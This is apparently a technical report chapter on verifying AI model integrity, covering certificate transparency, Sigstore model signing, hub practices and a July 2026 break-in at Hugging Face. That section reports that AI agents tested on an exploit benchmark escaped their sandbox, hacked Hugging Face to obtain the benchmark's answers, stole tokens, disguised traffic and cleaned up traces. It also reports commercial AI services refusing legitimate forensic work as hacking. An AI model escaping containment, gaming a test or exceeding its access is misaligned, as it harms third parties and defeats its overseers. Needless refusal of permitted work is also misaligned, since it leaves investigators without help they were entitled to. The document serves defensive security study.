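The Symantec case is Certificate Transparency's clearest success. Since January 2015, Chrome had required logging for extended-validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found a draft certificate for google.com that it had neither requested nor authorised. Under the standard, issuing a false draft is as serious as issuing the certificate itself.

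Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google's engineers found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Loeb (2015) reports a further 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates the practice back to April 2009. One logged draft had exposed more than six years of bad practice, although Symantec said the certificates were only for testing and posed no risk.

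In the jabber.ru attack, someone intercepted traffic to the chat service's servers at two hosting companies in Germany, using certificates from Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues them automatically. ValdikSS (2023), in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode*, describes how the attack was discovered when one of these certificates expired and the attacker failed to replace it. According to The Record, the investigators could confirm only 90 days of interception but told users to assume that the attacker had read six months of messages. The certificates were in public logs, but nobody at the service was checking for them. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* lists monitoring the logs as the first way the operators could have detected the attack.

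The longest delay in the table happened to Cloudflare, which runs both a certificate log and a monitoring service. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public service for looking up the addresses of websites. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) gives three reasons why the company missed them. Cloudflare's monitor did not send alerts for certificates that name a numerical address, its staff could not keep up with the volume of legitimate certificates, and it had therefore not turned on alerts for all of its own domains. The company also misjudged two private reports before a message to a public mailing list reached the right team.

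Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's did. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them, but one from May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months. Discovery also depended on luck. Most programs that use such lookup services accept unlogged certificates, so these would still have worked if Fina had not logged them.

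Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and such a table can't include false certificates that nobody has noticed. The cases do suggest that a monitor needs a precise list of what to expect. A model publisher that makes a few dozen releases a year could compare every log entry under its name with its own release list, which is much easier than sorting through Cloudflare's certificates.

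### Split views

Monitoring works only if monitors and users see the same log. In a split view, a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the eight-entry tree, showing the victim one with a false certificate at d5 and everyone else one with a harmless entry there. Each version has its own root and grows by adding entries, so the inclusion and consistency proofs pass for both the victim and the monitors. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users therefore still have to trust each log's operator.

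Comparing the two signed tree heads would expose the operator, because they give different roots for the same number of entries. Several proposals therefore have users pass tree heads around, a technique known as gossip. In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015), browsers exchange tree heads with the web servers they visit. A country that intercepted all its citizens' traffic would be caught as soon as one participating browser reached a participating server outside the interception. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) instead uses routers and other network equipment, which can collect tree heads as they pass through.

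Gossip between browsers is difficult because they have no standard way to contact one another, and home routers and firewalls often block direct connections. Treitz and Künnemann also found that gossip can prove that an operator showed two histories, but not that an authority issued a false certificate, because a tree head doesn't contain the certificate.

With witnesses, users don't need to talk to one another. A witness stores the latest tree head it has seen from each log. The operator sends the witness a consistency proof with each new tree head, and the witness co-signs only if the proof passes. Users accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness that has signed one eight-entry tree will not sign another with a different root. Researchers built this into Google's log software as an experiment, described in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized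 Witness Cosigning* (2015).

If users accept too few witness signatures, a log operator can show different histories to different people without being caught. Suppose a log has ten witnesses and users accept any three signatures. The operator could show one history to three witnesses and a different one to the remaining seven, and every witness would sign honestly. Valsorda's remedy is for monitors to obtain signatures from at least eight witnesses. Since 3 + 8 is more than 10, at least one witness would have to sign both histories, which an honest witness won't do.

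The same arithmetic applies to Valsorda's own service, which has three witnesses and requires two signatures. If monitors also accept any two signatures, one dishonest witness is enough to create a split view, because it can sign both histories while each honest witness sees only one. Valsorda writes that a split view would take a colluding quorum, meaning two dishonest witnesses, but that is true only if monitors wait for all three signatures.

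Witnesses also have to be independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians, but one team at Google operates the network. The article acknowledges that more independent organisations are needed. Even with reliable witnesses, a log still needs monitors, because witnesses don't read the entries.

### Why not use a blockchain?

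Users of a certificate log need only assurance that everyone sees the same list. People often propose a blockchain for this purpose, since it is also a public record that is hard to alter, but a blockchain such as Bitcoin's solves a harder problem. Bitcoin's users have to agree on the order of payments, because otherwise someone could spend the same coin twice, and no central operator decides it for them. Certificates don't conflict in this way, since a website can have several valid ones at once.

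Witnesses can prevent split views much more efficiently than a blockchain such as Bitcoin. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) shows that they can do this by reaching "a loose form of consensus" without communicating with one another. Each witness needs to store only one tree head per log. Valsorda reports that collecting their signatures adds less than a second, whereas Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and cautious users wait for several.

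Advocates of blockchains reply that a log still has an operator, who can refuse entries, go offline or give in to political pressure, and that somebody has to choose the witnesses. A large public blockchain has no single operator to pressure, and thousands of computers hold copies. The objection is serious for a system with only one log. On the web, a certificate authority that one operator turns away can go to another, and monitors may keep full copies. The standard's procedure for closing a log is to stop accepting entries, sign a final tree head and keep the data available until the certificates expire or appear in other logs.

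A more modest proposal is to keep the log and periodically copy its root into an existing blockchain. This would give a log with few witnesses an outside record that its operator couldn't quietly revise. But it would expose a split view only if users compared their own tree heads with the blockchain, and most would have to rely on someone else's software to do so. It also wouldn't help anyone recognise false entries such as Fina's certificates, which sat in the logs for 18 months.

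## Sigstore: signing open models and logging the signatures

Sigstore, an open-source project created after the SolarWinds attack, applies the design of the web's certificate logs to software. Developers sign what they release, and a public log records each signature, so a publisher can find out when somebody else signs in its name. In April 2025, Google announced a model-signing library, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, that extends this to AI. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature whenever a model is uploaded to a hub, added to an application or used as the starting point for another model.

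### Signing without a permanent key

A publisher that signs with an ordinary private key has to keep it secret for years, and a thief who copies it can sign files until somebody notices. With Sigstore, the publisher needs each key for only a few minutes. Two services, Fulcio and Rekor, make this possible. Fulcio is a certificate authority that issues certificates to people and programs instead of websites, and Rekor is the public log.

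Suppose a lab has a folder containing a new model's weights, its settings and its tokenizer, the file that determines how text is split into pieces for the model. Signing the folder takes seven steps:

1. An engineer logs in to her account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft. The provider returns an identity token, a signed statement that she controls the account. An automated training system can obtain a token in its own name.
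2. The signing program on her computer creates a new private key and public key.
3. The program sends Fulcio the token, the public key and a small signature proving that it holds the private key. Fulcio checks them and issues a certificate that ties the public key to her identity, typically for 10 minutes.
4. The program hashes every file in the folder and lists the names and digests in a manifest.
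5. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
6. The program sends the signature, the certificate and a digest of the signed data to Rekor, which adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof. The weights never leave the lab's computer.
7. The program packs the manifest, signature, certificate and proof into one file, called a bundle, which the lab publishes beside the model. Nobody needs the private key any more, so the program can delete it.

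The signed manifest shows which files belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file had its own signature instead, people could mix files from different releases and every file would still pass verification. An attacker could then pair new weights with an old, unsafe settings file. When one file changes, the publisher has to rehash only that file before signing the new manifest.

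Contrary to another of Red Hat's arguments, checking a single signature over an entire model doesn't require loading it all into memory, because a hash function can read its input piece by piece. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed models of up to 2.3 terabytes using no more than 700 megabytes of memory.

Temporary keys replace the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen account. A copied key is usable for only minutes, but an intruder who takes over the engineer's account can obtain new certificates. The change is probably worthwhile, since most companies have more practice protecting accounts than signing keys. However, everyone also has to trust the login provider and Fulcio. A dishonest login provider could issue false tokens, and an intruder at Fulcio could issue certificates in anyone's name, much as the intruder at DigiNotar did.

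Logging signatures gives a company a way to find out if a rogue insider has released models as if the company had signed them. It doesn't stop an insider with access to the right account from releasing them, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* claims that it does.

### Checking the bundle

A user who downloads the model runs a program that makes four checks:

1. Fulcio issued the certificate, and it names the identity and login provider that the user expects.
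2. The public key in the certificate verifies the signature on the manifest.
3. Rekor's log includes the entry, and the publisher signed before the certificate expired.
4. The digest of each downloaded file matches the manifest.

The third check needs a trustworthy record of when the model was signed. Without one, a user checking the model a year later couldn't tell whether someone had signed it during those 10 minutes or long afterwards with an old key.

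Red Hat demonstrates the process with a small model from IBM's Granite family. The check succeeds on the original folder but fails with a "signature mismatch" error after the tester deletes the settings file, even though the weights are unchanged.

Only the user can supply the expected identity. IBM tells people to check its Granite models against the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. Somebody who registered a similar address could sign an altered model, log the signature and produce a bundle that passes every other check. Sigstore's program therefore requires the user to enter both the identity and the login service, but it can't check where they came from. Copying them from the model's download page is no safer than relying on a digest printed there. The publisher's own website or a record of who signed the previous release is a better source.

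An attacker may find it easier to delete a signature than to forge one. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes signature checks for KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. In his design, a model doesn't start if its signature is missing or the checking program crashes. A milder setting starts the model with a warning, but he recommends it only as a temporary stage because it provides no protection. Most models are unsigned, so a company that refused every unsigned model would have little to run. It could start by requiring signatures from publishers it knows always sign.

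A signature from the right identity doesn't prove that the user has the right model. If IBM signed its whole Granite family with one identity, an attacker who controlled the download could substitute a different Granite model or an outdated version. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that users also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version.

Kliukovkin says that checking a Sigstore signature requires access to the public services, and so advises companies whose servers are cut off from the internet to use ordinary keys. But Meiklejohn and colleagues checked their signatures entirely offline, using the proof in the bundle. They may disagree because of the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor, which a user's program can download in advance but has to update occasionally.

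### One format, with or without a public log

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that also hosts Sigstore, published a standard format for these bundles. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) says the format works with any type of model and any common method of managing keys. Only some of these methods involve a public log.

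| How the publisher signs | What the user must know in advance | Public log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore's public services | The publisher's identity and login provider | Yes |
| A company's private copy of Sigstore | The identity, provider and the private services' keys | Not required |
| A certificate from a public or private authority | The authority's certificate | Not required |
| A self-signed certificate | That certificate | Not required |
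| A plain key pair | The public key | Not required |

A company may have good reasons to avoid the public log, since an entry could reveal that an unreleased model exists and a secure site may have no internet connection. Signing with a private key may be enough for models that never leave the company.

The choice of signing method matters for a public release because a thief who steals a plain key can sign an altered model without leaving any public record. But every method produces the same kind of file, so users can't tell from a "signed" badge or the signature file's name whether the publisher used a log.

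### How long signing and checking take

Almost all the work is hashing, because the signature itself covers only a short manifest. Meiklejohn and colleagues speed this up by splitting large files into chunks, C₁ to Cₙ, normally of 1 gigabyte each. The program hashes the chunks separately and then hashes the list of results:

**digest = H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))**

Splitting the file before hashing it gives a different result from hashing it whole, so the verifier has to split it the same way. The researchers timed the method on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory.

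| Model | Size of repository | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.88 seconds | 1.36 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 seconds | 1.48 seconds |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.73 seconds | 2.23 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167.4 seconds | 168.3 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,940.6 seconds | 1,941.2 seconds |

Signing adds less than a second at any model size, and most of that is spent waiting for Rekor. Hashing time rises much more steeply than model size. Llama-3.1-70B is about five and a half times as large as gemma-7b but took nearly 100 times as long to hash. The operating system could keep a copy of the smaller models in the server's memory, but the larger ones had to be read from disk. At the speeds the server reached on the larger models, hashing the 14-gigabyte model would still take only about 8 to 12 seconds, but the figures at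 the top of the table are a best case.

Verification adds only about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time, but the verifier has to hash the files too, so checking the entire Llama-3.1-405B repository on this server would take about 32 minutes. The publisher hashes the files once per release, but careful users have to repeat the hashing after every download.

Hashing a file as it arrives avoids most of this delay. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 gigabytes to a cloud server in about 37 minutes. Hashing during the download made no measurable difference to the total time, but hashing afterwards added 53%, because the server had to read everything from the disk again. The disk handled only about 130 megabytes a second, so the processor had ample time to compute the hash. On faster equipment, hashing might slow the download slightly. The test covered only the digest, not the signature.

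A check at download can't detect changes made later on the user's disk. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks the model each time it loads, using the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times faster than ordinary hashing on a central processor.

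The larger figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that the model-signing library did not support at its launch. Ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and with that function the researchers' main GPU was at most 30 times faster. Gan and Ghodsi also compared their program with hashing the file in sequence rather than with the chunked method. They report that sequential hashing took up to 26 seconds for an 8.6-gigabyte model on a central processor, while Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed 14 gigabytes in under a second. The machines differed, but much of the improvement evidently comes from hashing many pieces at once, which doesn't require a GPU.

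Sentry's main benefit is checking the copy of the weights that will run. It works only on NVIDIA hardware, and the largest model tested was 8.6 gigabytes. Because it hashes the weights in the GPU's memory, users would still need to check the settings and other files separately.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system that works on several makes of GPU. They object that an intruder could tamper with the checking program itself, and they propose to use secure hardware to verify that it is unaltered. That part of their design depends on Intel features that were not yet available. They also claim to hash a gigabyte in less than a millisecond, which would require reading more than a terabyte a second, roughly the full memory bandwidth of a large GPU.

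### Which hubs sign their models

By the end of 2026, signing was routine at NVIDIA but still experimental or optional at the other main hubs.

| Publisher or hub | What it signs | Whose identity the user checks | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | All models that NVIDIA publishes there | NVIDIA's certificate | Not part of the documented check |
| Kaggle | Uploads, in a 2025 prototype | The uploader's Kaggle account | Yes |
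| Hugging Face | Changes to a repository, if the publisher chooses | The holder of a personal key | No |
| IBM's Granite models | Model folders, as an experimental feature | A named IBM address | Yes |

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. Sigstore lists NGC as an adopter of its technology, and NVIDIA's signature files end in ".sigstore". But NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to check the signatures against a certificate, without consulting a log. Users download that certificate from NGC, which also supplies the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three, and only users who had kept the old certificate or obtained it elsewhere would notice.

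The signature also identifies NVIDIA even when another company developed the model, as in NVIDIA's own example, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A successful check shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but the user has to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's release. NVIDIA's signature is still useful if NVIDIA has repackaged the model, because Meta's own signature would no longer match.

Kaggle's prototype requires less work from publishers. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), users upload models as usual, and the hub obtains a certificate in the uploader's name, signs the model and logs the signature. The hub then checks the signature and displays the result. OpenSSF calls this an experiment but, in the same article, counts Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated signing.

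Having the hub sign models is convenient but adds risks. A hub that both confirms its users' identities and signs for them could sign an altered model in any user's name, and so could an intruder who controlled it. Someone with a stolen upload token would get a genuine signature automatically. In both cases the downloader's check would pass, and the misuse would probably go unnoticed unless the publisher read the log. Signing at upload also does not detect changes made between training and upload. Sigstore suggests signing as soon as the training program saves the model.

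Hugging Face relies mainly on scanning. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how the hub scans uploads for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords, and labels files safe if they pass. These scans can't show that a file came from its supposed publisher. Signatures can, but they are optional on the hub, and fewer than 2% of models have them according to the latest estimate, which comes from studies published in 2023 and 2024.

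Programmers sign more often, but rarely with Sigstore. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion recorded code changes and found signatures on 17.59%. Only 0.02% of the signed changes used Sigstore or a similar certificate. The last figure understates Sigstore's use because developers mostly use it to sign finished releases, but it suggests that people change their habits slowly.

Whether publishers sign their packages depends heavily on whether the registry requires it. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures. PyPI made them optional, and so few publishers supplied usable ones that it eventually dropped support for that type of signature.

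Someone also has to check the signatures, and Kliukovkin found that companies running models still had to arrange this themselves. Sigstore has released an add-on for Kubernetes, the system that many companies use to manage servers, that can check a model's signature before the model starts. The company has to install the add-on and mark the models it should check. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that many publishers sign only some of a release's files, which leaves the rest open to tampering.

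### Who reads Rekor

Sigstore aims to keep Rekor available 99.5% of the time, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month. An outage can delay new signatures, but users can still check old ones. Publishers are responsible for reading the entries.

*Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, a funding request to OpenSSF, states that "A signature present in an unaudited log adds little value." It also notes that Fulcio keeps a separate public log of the certificates it issues, and that there was no known effort to compare it with Rekor, the signature log. A certificate with no matching signature in Rekor could mean that someone obtained it to sign files in secret.

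OpenSSF then paid for improvements to rekor-monitor, a free program that searches new entries for a chosen identity. Trail of Bits made the improvements, which let anyone with a GitHub repository run the program there. In December 2025, a service that would email publishers about new signatures was still a proposal.

Monitoring a log for misuse of a signing identity can be difficult. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes the company's attempt to do this for the identity that signs AICR, one of its software tools. An automated system makes those signatures, so they have no email address or permanent key that Rekor's search function could look up. NVIDIA would have had to read every entry from every Sigstore user, but its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Model publishers could face the same problem if they followed Sigstore's advice to let their training systems sign automatically.

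Rekor's second version, released in October 2025, makes this much easier. It stores the log as static files, each containing a batch of entries, which monitors can download in bulk. NVIDIA found that scanning it was about 100 times faster, so one computer could keep up. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes several other changes:

- Sigstore starts a new log periodically, roughly every year, and closes the old one, so no single log grows forever.
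- A separate service supplies the timestamps.
- The search function is gone, although Sigstore plans a replacement whose answers users can verify.
- Adding an entry takes a few seconds, because the log processes entries in batches.
- Witnesses will co-sign the log, a feature that Sigstore described at the time as coming soon.

Sigstore planned to move everyone to the new version of its log, but in 2026 it announced that its public service would keep the first version as the default for the foreseeable future. The new version requires changes to users' software, and the coming switch to signatures that can withstand quantum computers will require more, so Sigstore would rather not disrupt users twice. Most new signatures will therefore continue to go into the first version, which is harder to monitor.

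This also weakens monitoring for publishers that have switched. NVIDIA now records its AICR signatures in the new log, but its checking program accepts entries from either version. Someone who stole the signing identity could use the old log, where NVIDIA found monitoring impractical, and users' checks would still pass. To prevent this, the program would have to reject any release made after the switch whose signature is only in the old log.

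Sigstore also provides a copy of its first log for researchers, in a database that handles large queries, and publishers can search it too. This would let a small publisher look for its own name without running a monitor. But the log's inclusion and consistency proofs don't cover the database, so a publisher that finds nothing has to trust that the copy is complete and up to date.

### How SCITT differs

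The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). As with Sigstore, a publisher signs a statement under its own identity, and a public log records it. The log's operator returns a receipt, which does the same job as the inclusion proof in a Sigstore bundle.

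Sigstore is a working service with its own certificate authority and log, whereas SCITT is a set of rules that many operators could follow. SCITT also requires the COSE signature format, while Sigstore is more flexible. Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore partly for this reason and partly because SCITT's developers still described their work in 2025 as unsuitable for production use. They also considered Sigsum, which logs signatures but leaves publishers to manage their own keys, and the Notary Project, which has no transparency log.

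For models, the most important difference between Rekor and SCITT may be who decides what goes into the log. Rekor accepts properly signed entries from anyone and leaves publishers to spot the false ones. A SCITT operator applies a registration policy, which could, for example, admit statements about Granite models only from IBM. Such a policy would keep some impostors' entries out of the log, so publishers would have fewer to look for. But it would also let the operator turn away legitimate publishers, and it wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over IBM's signing identity.

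## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Few models on Hugging Face are signed, so almost everyone who downloads from the site trusts it to supply the right file. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how the agents escaped from the test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and tried to get them. They broke in by uploading a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and later run the agents' commands.

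Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The IT company noze, in its summary *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent the first two days mostly on escaping, setting up and scouting, and OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own systems to 11–13 July.

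A model hub is a single point of trust because it stores the weights, displays their digest, keeps the version history, shows which account uploaded them and labels the file safe or unsafe. An intruder who controlled all of these could replace a model and make every record on the site match the replacement. A few models account for so many downloads that replacing only those would affect many users.

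### What the agents could read and change

| System | What the agents did | What such access could allow |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Found 14 access tokens with permission to write | Uploading files in those users' names |
| Dataset servers | Ran commands on 41 of them and read their secrets | Altering what those servers send to users |
| Server clusters | Took full control of at least one production machine and gained administrator rights | Altering other software that runs there |
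| File storage | Forged a token and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file | Reading private files |
| Source code | Copied four private repositories and modified a private one | Changing Hugging Face's own software, if someone merged the edit |
| Internal dataset database | Read it | According to noze, the agents never wrote to it |

OpenAI's report lists no altered public model. The file storage matters most for model integrity, and the report describes a read-only token for it. But noze says the agents had recovered a key for signing identity tokens and could create valid ones at will. If the storage service would also have accepted a write permission signed with that key, the agents could have replaced files without breaking into anything else.

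The agents wrote to public parts of the hub by uploading malicious datasets, sending commands through a public dataset and storing stolen files in public repositories. Hugging Face's assurance about tampering must therefore mean that the agents did not alter material that other people had published and relied on.

### What Hugging Face checked

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It makes a stronger claim about the company's own container images and published packages, which were "verified clean". The disclosure gives no method for either claim. Hugging Face published it three days after the intrusion ended and four days before OpenAI realised that its models were probably responsible, so Hugging Face did not yet have OpenAI's records.

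According to noze's summary of the timeline, the published images and packages matched their expected digests, and a review of the source code found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or changes to automated workflows. Network records ruled out bulk copying of the internal database. The only datasets noze lists as confirmed accessed are five that contain solutions to security challenges.

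Comparing digests is a good check, but its value depends on where the expected digests came from. A match against a list that Hugging Face had stored outside the affected systems would be strong evidence. If the list came from a build system that the intruder had reached, a package altered during the build could still match it, as happened with SolarWinds. This is a realistic concern because the agents triggered one of Hugging Face's automated build workflows and made it contact an outside address.

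The finding about source code also seems to conflict with OpenAI's later account that the agents modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. Someone closed the request and deleted the branch, and the change never reached a release. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face's review described only the code that remained afterwards, but such a review would also have missed any other change that the agents had made and undone.

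*Dead drops in public*, a sponsored SC Media article by outside security researchers, leaves another question unresolved. The researchers collected 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories and found a change to a container image, but could not determine its purpose. The files cover less than nine hours of the campaign, which is too little to establish whether the change mattered.

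### Whether an outsider could repeat the checks

Outsiders can repeat part of the work for public models. Anyone who downloaded a model before 9 July can hash the old copy, download the same version again and compare the digests. For a popular model, thousands of people could do this independently. But the comparison covers only what the hub serves now, so it can't reveal a file that an intruder swapped on 11 July and restored on 13 July.

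Outsiders can also compare Hugging Face's published packages with older copies or with digests recorded earlier. They can't inspect the private repositories, the database or the server logs. Hugging Face said it was working with outside forensic specialists, but noze still listed independent confirmation as missing after the timeline came out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the incident without taking payment from OpenAI, but it studied how the agents behaved rather than auditing the hub's files.

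### No evidence of tampering, or evidence of no tampering

"No evidence of tampering" means that investigators looked and found nothing, which is reassuring only if they would probably have found tampering had it occurred. Let *t* be the probability, before the review, that the intruder altered a given model, and *q* the probability that the review would detect the alteration. After a clean review, the remaining probability is:

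**t(1 − q) / (1 − tq)**

Suppose *t* is 2%. If the review would catch half of all alterations, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 1%. If it would catch 99%, the probability falls to about 0.02%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two results is why the review's method matters more than the wording of the announcement. Comparing a file with a digest made before the break-in and kept out of the intruder's reach would detect practically any difference that remained, so a match would be evidence of no tampering, at least for that file at that moment.

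The completeness of a search through logs is harder to measure. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, on the link blog skybrian, quotes Hugging Face as describing the actions "that we were able to recover", which leaves open how many it could not recover. The agents had disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. The agents also spent part of the last day cleaning up.

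The best reason to think that *t* was small is that the agents were looking for answers to a test, and replacing a popular language model would not have supplied any. Still, SC Media reports that their tools went far beyond what the search required. The agents also tried substitution inside OpenAI. They made a cache of container images store their own content under the name of a trusted image, so that a machine in the test would run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the content.

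### One model, with and without a logged signature

A hypothetical lab publishes a model on 1 June, and its weights file has digest *d*. On 11 July, an intruder with write access to the hub's storage replaces the file with an altered one whose digest is *d′*.

If the only digest is on the hub, the intruder changes that too. A user who downloads the model on 12 July computes *d′*, sees *d′* on the page and concludes that the model is unaltered. The swap is discovered only if someone compares the file with an older copy or the altered model misbehaves noticeably.

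Suppose the lab had signed *d* in June, using Sigstore or a similar system, and the signature was in a log the hub does not run. The user's check would fail, because the signature covers *d*. The intruder could respond in several ways.

| What the intruder does | Digest on the hub only | Signed by the publisher and logged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the weights | The user sees nothing wrong | The check fails |
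| Also deletes the signature | There was none to delete | The check fails if the user insists on a signature |
| Signs under a different name | Unnecessary | The check fails if the user knows whose name to expect |
| Restores an old signed release | The user sees nothing wrong | The check passes unless the user specifies the version |
| Signs with the lab's stolen identity | Unnecessary | The check passes, but the lab can see the extra entry in the log |

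The log matters only in the last row.

Users who never check the signature get some protection from those who do, but mainly when the model is popular. If the model had 10,000 downloads a day and one user in a hundred verified the signature, about 100 checks would fail on the first day, and somebody would probably report the problem. At the same rate, the first failure for a model with ten downloads a day would take about ten days to appear.

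Signatures would also have improved the investigation. On 14 July, Hugging Face could have hashed every signed model and compared the hashes with the logged entries, and outsiders could have repeated the check for public models. Signatures and logs would not have kept the agents out or protected the secrets and private files they read.

Commercial AI services refused to analyse the attack data for the investigators because they misclassified the work as hacking, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The disclosure gives the model's address on the hub. If the investigators downloaded their copy from there after the break-in began, they were relying on a file from the system they were investigating.

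### What pinning protects

Users can get some of this protection without signatures. Hugging Face keeps each model's history in Git, a system for tracking versions of code. Every saved version, or revision, has an identifier calculated from its contents and the history before it. A program that requests a model by name normally receives the newest revision, but it can keep requesting the same revision by including that revision's identifier, which is called pinning.

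Pinning a model to a specific revision is very effective against unwanted updates. If an attacker uploads altered weights to a publisher's account, the upload creates a new revision, and users who pinned the old one don't receive it.

The identifier is less reliable when the intruder controls the hub, because the hub could send different bytes in response to the same request. It then helps only if the user's software recalculates it, or the digests it depends on, from the files that arrive. A program that instead trusts the hub to send the matching files is treating the identifier as just a name, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's image cache worked by attaching new content to a trusted name.

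Pinning a file's digest avoids this problem. The user stores *d* with her own code, and her program hashes every download and stops if the result differs from *d*. A company that had pinned its models before 9 July could have confirmed, without asking Hugging Face, that later downloads were unchanged.

Pinning does not protect the first download. Someone who first fetched the hypothetical model on 12 July would have pinned *d′*. The check would then keep accepting the altered file, and would reject the genuine weights once the hub restored them. A digest copied from the model's page is no safer, so the user needs a second source, such as a colleague's older copy.

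The problem returns whenever the publisher releases a new version, because the user has to choose a new digest to trust. Users who never update avoid this, but they keep any flaws in the old version. If the publisher signs its releases, users don't have to choose a new digest each time, because they can check every release against the same identity.

### Stolen publisher credentials

An intruder who has a publisher's access token doesn't need to break into the hub. On 10 July, the day before they compromised Hugging Face's own servers, the agents found the 14 write tokens in a public dataset on the site and shared them with one another.

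They had used leaked tokens in the same way before. On 26 May, according to OpenAI, agents in an unrelated training run found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. They wrote a file to a repository linked to a user's account, created a private dataset and set up a Space to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in.

An intruder with a publisher's token can upload altered weights that look like an ordinary new release. The hub accepts the upload because the token is valid. The history shows the publisher's account and the digest on the page matches the altered file, so a check of the hub's own systems would find nothing wrong. Only the publisher knows that it didn't make the release, which is presumably why Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

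A separate signing identity stops this attack unless the thief has stolen it too, but automatic signing by the hub, as in Kaggle's prototype, doesn't stop it. Publishers whose build systems sign releases face a similar risk, because an intruder who can run commands in such a system, as the agents briefly did in Hugging Face's, may be able to get a model signed without copying any key. Restricting which workflows may sign would make this harder.

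### What Hugging Face changed afterwards

Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had responded to the intrusion by closing the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilding the affected machines, replacing stolen credentials, tightening the rules on what may run in its clusters and arranging for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme to test its defences with OpenAI's models.

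These measures should make another break-in less likely, but they don't give users a new way to check the models they download. The disclosure describes no change to how the hub signs files.

Hugging Face could start by regularly publishing the digests of all its public files in a log that outside witnesses co-sign, without waiting for publishers to adopt signing. After a break-in, anyone could then compare the hub's files with the last list published before the break-in. The list would not show that a publisher had approved a file, and it would also include files uploaded with a stolen token.

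## Fake and altered models uploaded in 2026

Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a model, so an attacker can distribute a malicious one without breaking into the site. In 2026, security researchers described three campaigns that worked this way, and a set of software flaws that would have made such uploads more dangerous. All of them relied on material around the weights, such as scripts, settings and templates, which researchers can find by reading the files. A backdoor in the weights is much harder to spot, so the lack of one in these reports is weak evidence that nobody uploaded one.

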